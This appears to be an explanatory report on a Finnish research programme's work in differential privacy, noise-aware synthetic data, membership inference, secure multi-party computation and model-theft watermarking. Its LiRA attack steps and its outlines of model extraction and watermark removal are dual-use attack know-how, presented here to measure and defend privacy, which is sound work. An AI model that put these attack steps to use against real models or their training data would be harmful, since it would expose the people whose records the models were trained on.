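In *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Räisä, Kaski and colleagues (2022) developed NAPSU-MQ, a method whose final confidence intervals account for the noise added to protect privacy. FCAI's flagship grant helped to fund the work.

1. The data holder chooses a set of summary queries. Each one counts the records with a certain combination of values, such as women with a high income.
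2. The data holder computes the counts, adds Gaussian noise to them and does not use the real data again.
3. A Bayesian model estimates what population could have produced the noisy counts. It uses the maximum entropy distribution, which matches the counts on average and assumes as little as possible about everything else.
4. The data holder draws one set of parameters θ from the posterior and generates a whole synthetic dataset with it, then repeats this with fresh parameters, for example 100 times.
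5. The analyst runs an ordinary analysis on every dataset and combines the results.

The third step makes the method noise-aware. If n is the number of records and σ² the variance of the privacy noise, the model treats the noisy counts s̃ as

$$\tilde{s}\sim\mathcal{N}\left(n\mu(\theta),\; n\Sigma(\theta)+\sigma^2 I\right),$$

where μ(θ) and Σ(θ) are the mean and covariance of the query answers for one random person. In the example with a single count, the two parts of the variance are the 210 from sampling and the 400 from privacy noise.

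The last step uses Rubin's rules, which the statistician Donald Rubin first devised for surveys with missing answers. Each of the m datasets gives an estimate and a variance for that estimate. The combined estimate is the average. Its variance is

$$T=\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)b-\bar{v},$$

where b is the variance between the m estimates and v̄ is the average of the m reported variances. In the example, the estimates differ because the parameters do, which contributes about 610, and because each dataset is a fresh random sample, which contributes another 210. So b is about 820 and v̄ about 210. With many datasets T comes to about 610, which gives the correct interval of ±48. The extra datasets cost no privacy, because the data holder generates all of them from the same noisy counts.

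Räisä and colleagues first tested NAPSU-MQ on artificial data with known answers, using 2,000 records and 100 repetitions. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Four existing generators gave intervals that were too narrow even at ε = 100, where there is almost no privacy. A fifth, PrivLCM, gave intervals that were much too wide. Removing the multiple datasets from NAPSU-MQ made its intervals overconfident too, as did removing the noise model when ε was below 1.

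On 46,043 records from the Adult dataset, NAPSU-MQ was the only method tested that produced properly calibrated intervals. The true population values are unknown, so the test was whether the intervals contained the coefficients calculated from the real data. Räisä and colleagues describe the intervals at ε = 1 as not much wider than ordinary ones. They also report that a NAPSU-MQ interval at about 75 per cent confidence was as wide as an ordinary 95 per cent interval. If the errors are roughly normal, the private interval is about 1.7 times as wide at equal confidence, which is like losing two thirds of the records.

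Whether the intervals are valid depends on the choice of queries. If an analyst studies the link between age and income but no query captured it, the synthetic data will not contain that link, and the interval can be wrong without any warning. The Adult experiment included queries chosen for the planned regression and used an algorithm to pick the rest. That algorithm used ε = 0.5, which the reported values of ε exclude. Noise affects small groups most, because every count receives the same amount, which is proportionally larger for a small count.

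NAPSU-MQ also works only with categorical data, so the data holder has to sort continuous values such as age into bands. The computation it needs grows quickly when the queries link many variables. On the Adult dataset, sampling the posterior took about four hours at ε = 1 and ten hours at ε = 0.1, while PGM, a comparable generator that does not account for the noise, took about 15 seconds.

### Bayesian analysis of synthetic data

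Rubin's rules produce conventional confidence intervals. A Bayesian analyst who wants a posterior instead can compute one from each synthetic dataset and mix them. *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2023) proves that, under standard conditions, this mixture approaches the correct posterior if there are many synthetic datasets, each much larger than the original.

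Estimating an average without privacy noise is the simplest example of why the synthetic datasets need to be large. If each one is c times as large as the original and the priors are weak, the variance of the mixture is about 1 + 2/c times the correct value. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.7 times the correct value when the datasets are the same size as the original, 18 per cent too large when they are five times that size, and 5 per cent too large when they are twenty times that size. The number of datasets has to grow as well, because larger datasets give narrower posteriors and a few narrow peaks cannot cover the whole range.

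The proof also requires the data holder's and the analyst's models to be compatible, a condition called congeniality. When the models are incompatible, an analyst who estimates an average while assuming the wrong variance still gets the data holder's posterior. But an analyst who estimates a variance while assuming the wrong average gets a result that matches neither party's posterior, and a larger synthetic dataset does not correct it.

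The same paper compared this approach with DPVI on Adult, which finally tested the uncertainty that DPVI reports. The DPVI posteriors were centred in roughly the right place, but for some coefficients they were too narrow to overlap with the posterior from the real data. They also did not narrow as ε rose, so their width did not reflect the amount of privacy noise. Räisä and colleagues warn that this would produce spurious findings. The comparison even gave DPVI an advantage, because the researchers had tuned it in 100 trials against the non-private answer without counting the privacy loss. The mixed posteriors had much better, though imperfect, coverage and were very wide for the two smallest racial groups.

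In *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference*, Alrawajfeh, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) then accounted for the privacy noise within variational inference. They report accurate coverage for linear regression with many variables, and well-calibrated predicted probabilities for logistic regression on the Adult dataset. The method works without synthetic data and covers models that earlier noise-aware methods could not handle.

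### Was the group first?

On its University of Helsinki web page, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and AI*, the group claims that it was the first to propose a method for generating and analysing anonymous synthetic data that allows reliable statistical inference. As worded, the claim is too broad. Twelve years before NAPSU-MQ, Charest's *How Can We Analyze Differentially-Private Synthetic Datasets?* (2010) showed that the usual combining rules fail for one simple private generator of count data. It also proposed a remedy, a Bayesian model that explicitly includes how the synthetic data were made, which is the central idea of noise-aware inference.

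*Model-based Differentially Private Data Synthesis and Statistical Inference* (Liu, 2016) also addressed inference from several private synthetic datasets before the Helsinki group did. According to Räisä and colleagues, Liu's method has to divide the privacy budget among the datasets, which severely limits their number, and its theory assumes weak privacy. The NAPSU-MQ paper claims only that no earlier method gave proper uncertainty estimates for general analyses of a population. This claim is narrower than the web page's and easier to defend, since Charest's model dealt with a single kind of count data. Even after NAPSU-MQ, Nombo and Charest (2024) wrote in *Inference with Combining Rules from Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets* that little was known about how to do such inference properly.

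### Publishing the statistics instead

If the noisy counts contain everything that the synthetic data can reveal about the real people, an analyst could work from the counts directly. Asiaee and Pal (2026), in *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families*, propose this for models in which a few averages summarise all the relevant information in the data. The data holder publishes those averages with noise, and a formula gives the variance of each estimate:

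$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\tilde{\theta})=\frac{1}{n}\hat{I}^{-1}+\sigma^2\hat{I}^{-2}.$$

Here Î, the Fisher information, measures how much information one record carries about the parameters. The first term is the usual sampling error and the second comes from the privacy noise. The same reasoning gives ±48 for the count of 300 people, without 100 synthetic datasets or hours of computing. Asiaee and Pal also prove that, in a simple case, the typical error of any private estimator is at least of order 1/(nε). This limit also applies to estimates from synthetic data.

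The direct approach is better when the data holder knows in advance which analysis people need and a few averages are enough for it. Otherwise, it is less flexible. In logistic regression, for instance, the average that Asiaee and Pal propose to publish leaves out the distribution of the predictors, so the analyst has to know or assume it. Räisä and colleagues defend synthetic data on similar grounds, arguing that most analysts have a model of individuals, and software to fit it to records, but would find it hard to write a model of noisy summary statistics.

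### Faults in the software

All these methods assume that the software provides the stated privacy. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited six implementations of three private generators and found violations in five. Four of those five read metadata directly from the private records. If a program takes the range of ages from the data, for example, the synthetic records may reveal that the data included someone aged 107. The fifth, a neural generator that had done well in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, had a fault in how it stopped training early.

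Common tests are poor at finding such faults. For one generator with a stated ε of 4, an attack using only the synthetic data detected no leakage. An attack that also used the fitted model, and was run on a dataset designed to be as revealing as possible, measured an ε of at least 3.10.

The audit did not cover Twinify, the group's own software for making synthetic data, which includes NAPSU-MQ. The most common fault could also arise there through careless use, because NAPSU-MQ assumes the possible values of every column are known. A data holder who takes them from the private records instead of a public codebook breaks the privacy guarantee before the algorithm runs.

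## How much do models leak in practice, and what has the programme done about other attacks?

Differential privacy limits what any attacker could learn, including one who already knows every other record in the dataset. Real attackers usually know less, so R4's researchers also run their own attacks on models to measure how much the models reveal. Honkela's group explains on the University of Helsinki's *Research* page that differential privacy makes models less useful, which isn't always acceptable, and that people need to know the practical risk before they can weigh it against the loss of usefulness.

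### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. In the University of Helsinki's *AI systems process private data, which is why they must not remember too much*, Honkela gives the example of a model trained on mental health patients' data to help the staff of a chat service. Anyone who found out that a person's record was in that data would know that the person had been a patient.

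The group mostly uses the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. The attacker must see how confident the model is in its answers and have similar data to train on.

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, about half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes its confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to a score, ln(p/(1 − p)).
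3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that had the record and another to the scores of those that did not.
4. The attacker calculates how much more likely the target's own score is under the first distribution than under the second. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the scores average 4 when the record was in the data and 2 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging one in 1,000 records that were not in the data must set the threshold at about 5.09, and then correctly flags about 14 per cent of the records that were. The false positive rate (FPR) is one in 1,000, and the true positive rate (TPR) is about 14 per cent.

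Researchers report the TPR at a low FPR because overall accuracy can hide serious leaks. For example, if an attack with a TPR of 3.2 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent is run on 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who were not, its overall accuracy is under 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. But of the 33 people it flags as being in the data, 32 were.

### What epsilon rules out

DP puts a ceiling on the TPR of every possible attack. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, use a theorem that Peter Kairouz and colleagues proved in 2015:

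$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \min\left\{e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta,\;\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR})\right\}.$$

The first limit comes from applying the definition of DP to the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member". The second comes from applying it to the outputs that lead to the answer "not a member", with the two datasets swapped.

At an FPR of 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 caps the TPR at about 0.0027, so even a perfect attacker gains very little. At ε = 8, the first limit is almost 3, which is too high to constrain a probability, and the second is 0.9997, so these limits alone rule out almost nothing.

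The actual limit on the TPR is lower, because a private algorithm satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs and each pair gives a different limit. If the privacy loss is exactly that of Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 implies a TPR of at most about 8 per cent at the same FPR. Pradhan and colleagues calculated the tightest limit over the curve for their models, and none of their attacks came close to it. They concluded that ε = 8 was enough to defend against these attacks. But a better attack could still exist, and only the calculated limit bounds how well it could do.

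### Larger datasets leak less on average

In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) studied models trained without DP. They took a vision transformer with 85.8 million parameters, already trained on public images, and trained a new final layer on six smaller datasets. They then attacked the resulting models with LiRA, using 256 shadow models.

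Models trained on a few images per class leaked heavily. On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 46 per cent of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent when there were 8 images per class, and 1.3 per cent when there were 2,048. On Patch Camelyon, a set of medical tissue images in two classes, the share identified fell from 3.2 per cent at 256 images per class to 0.2 per cent at 65,536.

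To explain the decline, Tobaben and colleagues analysed a much simpler classifier, which represents each class by the average of its S training examples. Adding one example x moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The attacker doesn't know the other examples, and their random variation moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The signal therefore shrinks faster than the noise that hides it, and for large S

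$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{|\langle x,\,x-m\rangle|}{\sqrt{x^{T}\Sigma x}}\cdot\frac{e^{-z^{2}/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where m is the true centre of the class, Σ describes how its examples vary, and z is the point of the standard normal distribution that matches the FPR. Four times as many examples halve the attacker's advantage. The real networks roughly followed this rule. On Patch Camelyon, 16 times as many images (4,096 instead of 256) cut the advantage at an FPR of 10 per cent from 16.6 to 4.4 percentage points, close to the predicted factor of four.

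Models with more classes tended to leak more, although the theory predicts that the number of classes makes no difference. With 32 images per class from CIFAR-100, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1 per cent rose from 3.5 per cent for two classes to 21.1 per cent for 64.

The rule also underestimated leakage from networks trained entirely on the sensitive data. When Carlini and colleagues tested such networks with 2,500 images per class, LiRA identified 8.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, several times the share it identified for the fine-tuned model with 2,048 per class. They used a stronger version of the attack, which may explain part of the gap.

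### The people who remain exposed

Average leakage can be low even when a few unusual people are at risk. In the formula above, leakage is larger for an example far from the centre of its class, such as a patient with a rare condition. Tobaben and colleagues therefore measured the risk to each Patch Camelyon image separately, using 257 models. As the amount of data grew, the attacker's advantage against the most exposed image fell much more slowly than the average advantage. At the fitted rate, halving the advantage against that image takes about 13 times as much data.

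They then estimated how many examples per class a two-class model would need before its measured leakage fell to the ceiling that DP guarantees.

| ε | Average record, FPR 10% | Average record, FPR 1% | Average record, FPR 0.1% | Most exposed record, FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
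| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

At ε = 1 and an FPR of 10 per cent, 160 examples per class are enough for the average record, but the most exposed record requires 7 million. The second figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated to about a hundred times the largest dataset tested, and the estimate for each image relies on only about 128 models trained on it. The highest of many thousands of such estimates will be partly due to chance, so it probably exaggerates the worst case.

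A low average risk measured on a large dataset is a poor reason to do without DP. The usual objection to DP is that protecting everyone against the worst case reduces accuracy, so a hospital with a good model and a low measured risk may reasonably decline to use it. This objection is weakest for large datasets. Tobaben and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pretrained model, training with DP often loses almost no accuracy. The objection is stronger for small datasets, where DP can require many times as much data for the same accuracy, but those datasets also leak most.

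### How much the result depends on the attack

Testing a model with a weak attack underestimates its leakage. LiRA normally assumes that the attacker knows the target model's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by the developer, such as learning rate and batch size. Pradhan and colleagues asked whether keeping these settings secret protects a model. They fine-tuned two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 or 100 images per class, and compared two ways of guessing the settings.

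Choosing the settings that made each shadow model most accurate worked badly. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the average TPR was a quarter of what LiRA achieved with the true settings. The other method, KL-LiRA, chooses the settings that make the shadow models' losses most similar to the target's. It did about as well as LiRA with the true settings, so keeping the settings secret gave the models no real protection. Keeping the type of network secret helped more, since the TPR of both methods fell by nearly 93 per cent when the attacker guessed the type wrong.

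The same study examined an omission in many published privacy guarantees. Developers often try out settings on the private data and leave those trials out of the stated ε, as the group's own 2023 study of small datasets did. Pradhan and colleagues compared models tuned on their training data with models tuned on separate data and found no statistically significant increase in leakage, though they note that this doesn't prove there is none. The result suggests that the known formulas, which raise ε substantially for every trial, overstate the privacy loss in ordinary cases.

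*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks. LiRA was the strongest in most settings, and 64 shadow models were enough for stable results. The strongest attacks worked about equally well whether training changed the whole network or only a small part, so developers can choose between the two on accuracy alone.

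The exception was the inverse Hessian attack, which assumes that the attacker can see the model's parameters and knows every training record except the one in question. On Patch Camelyon it beat LiRA by a wide margin when the dataset was large, and its success did not fall steadily with more data. The simple classifier shows why this could happen. A larger dataset protects a record only if the attacker doesn't know the other examples. An attacker who knows them can subtract their effect, much as anyone could work out the newcomer's salary from the firm's two averages.

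All three of these studies credit FCAI's flagship grant.

### Computing together without a trusted party

R4's stated aims also include security. In an October 2020 poster, FCAI described adversaries who steal data, steal models or evade them, but said the focus was "mainly on privacy" for the time being. That still seems true, since all six of FCAI's news stories on the subject concern privacy and only one also mentions information security.

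R4's work on secure multi-party computation also serves privacy. In a simple example of the technique, three clinics want to know their total number of cases without revealing their own counts of 12, 30 and 25. Each clinic splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, ignoring hundreds. The first might split 12 into 57, 81 and 74, which add up to 212. Each clinic keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others, then adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the result. Ignoring hundreds again, the announced results add up to the correct total of 67. No clinic has learned another's count from the numbers it received, although each can still draw conclusions from the total.

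The total still needs noise. If 100 hospitals each protected their own count with noise of standard deviation 20, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 200. If they instead sum their counts without revealing them, each can add noise of standard deviation 2, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 20, the same as if one trusted party had collected the counts and added the noise. Colluding hospitals can subtract their own noise, so a practical system has to add somewhat more.

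According to the poster, Heikkilä and colleagues developed a method in 2017 that combines DP with secure multi-party computation, so that participants do not have to rely on a single trusted party. The method predates the flagship funding. FCAI also listed work in preparation on combining different data about the same people, for example when one institution holds their medical records and another their incomes.

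### Stealing models

Most R4-related research on stolen models comes from N. Asokan, Sebastian Szyller and colleagues at Aalto. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a company's online model and trains a copy on the answers. The copy can compete with the original, even though the attacker never had access to the original's parameters or training data.

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues developed stronger extraction attacks and a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a customer's queries. The detector caught every earlier attack with no false alarms, but *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it is unsuitable for several newer attacks, including one that uses natural images, because their queries look too much like ordinary use.

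*DAWN* (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2019) describes a system meant to let owners prove that a model was stolen. The system deliberately gives wrong answers to fewer than 0.5 per cent of queries and records which ones. A secret key determines the choice, so the same query always gets the same answer. A copy trained on the answers memorises the errors too. If the owner later finds a suspicious model, a judge can put the recorded queries to it and count how many of the errors it repeats.

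The test needs few altered answers, and 109 were enough for a model with ten classes. An unrelated model would repeat each altered answer about one time in ten, so it is extremely unlikely to repeat more than half of them. Szyller and colleagues extracted six models and identified all six copies, which repeated between 71 and 100 per cent of the altered answers. They also found that a thief with unlimited suitable data could remove the watermark and keep the copy accurate. With limited data, which is usual in model theft, the removal methods they tested failed or ruined the copy.

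A more basic problem is that the accuser may be dishonest. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that someone can prepare false evidence that implicates even models nobody stole. This works because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes on specially altered inputs. The false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, including DAWN, and against a commercial Amazon service. Two of DAWN's inventors, Szyller and Asokan, co-wrote the paper and so helped to show that a positive result is weaker evidence than they had thought. The paper suggests ways to strengthen the schemes, but a court should not rely on such a test without checking how the accuser chose the queries.

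These papers are best counted as work by people close to R4. FCAI does not name Asokan or Szyller among the programme's professors, although it describes its list as unfinished. The clearest link is Aalto, one of FCAI's founders. Asokan has since moved to the University of Waterloo in Canada. Szyller went to Intel Labs and has returned to Aalto as an assistant professor. According to his Aalto profile, *Sebastian Szyller*, the university's new Trustworthy and Adversarial Computing Lab will study how to protect both models and data. The lab would fill an obvious gap in R4, but the profile does not connect it to FCAI.

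Several of Szyller's papers with Asokan examine how protections interfere with one another when combined. For instance, DAWN works only if the copy memorises individual wrong answers, but DP limits how much a model can memorise from a single example.

### Two meanings of "robust"

In security research, a robust model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to mislead it. Honkela's group names such inputs as a weakness of machine learning and lists "robust machine learning" among its subjects, but describes its own work there as methods for quantifying uncertainty. NAPSU-MQ is robust in the sense that its confidence intervals widen to account for privacy noise. Quantifying uncertainty doesn't make a model safe from attackers, because someone who alters an input may be able to make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.
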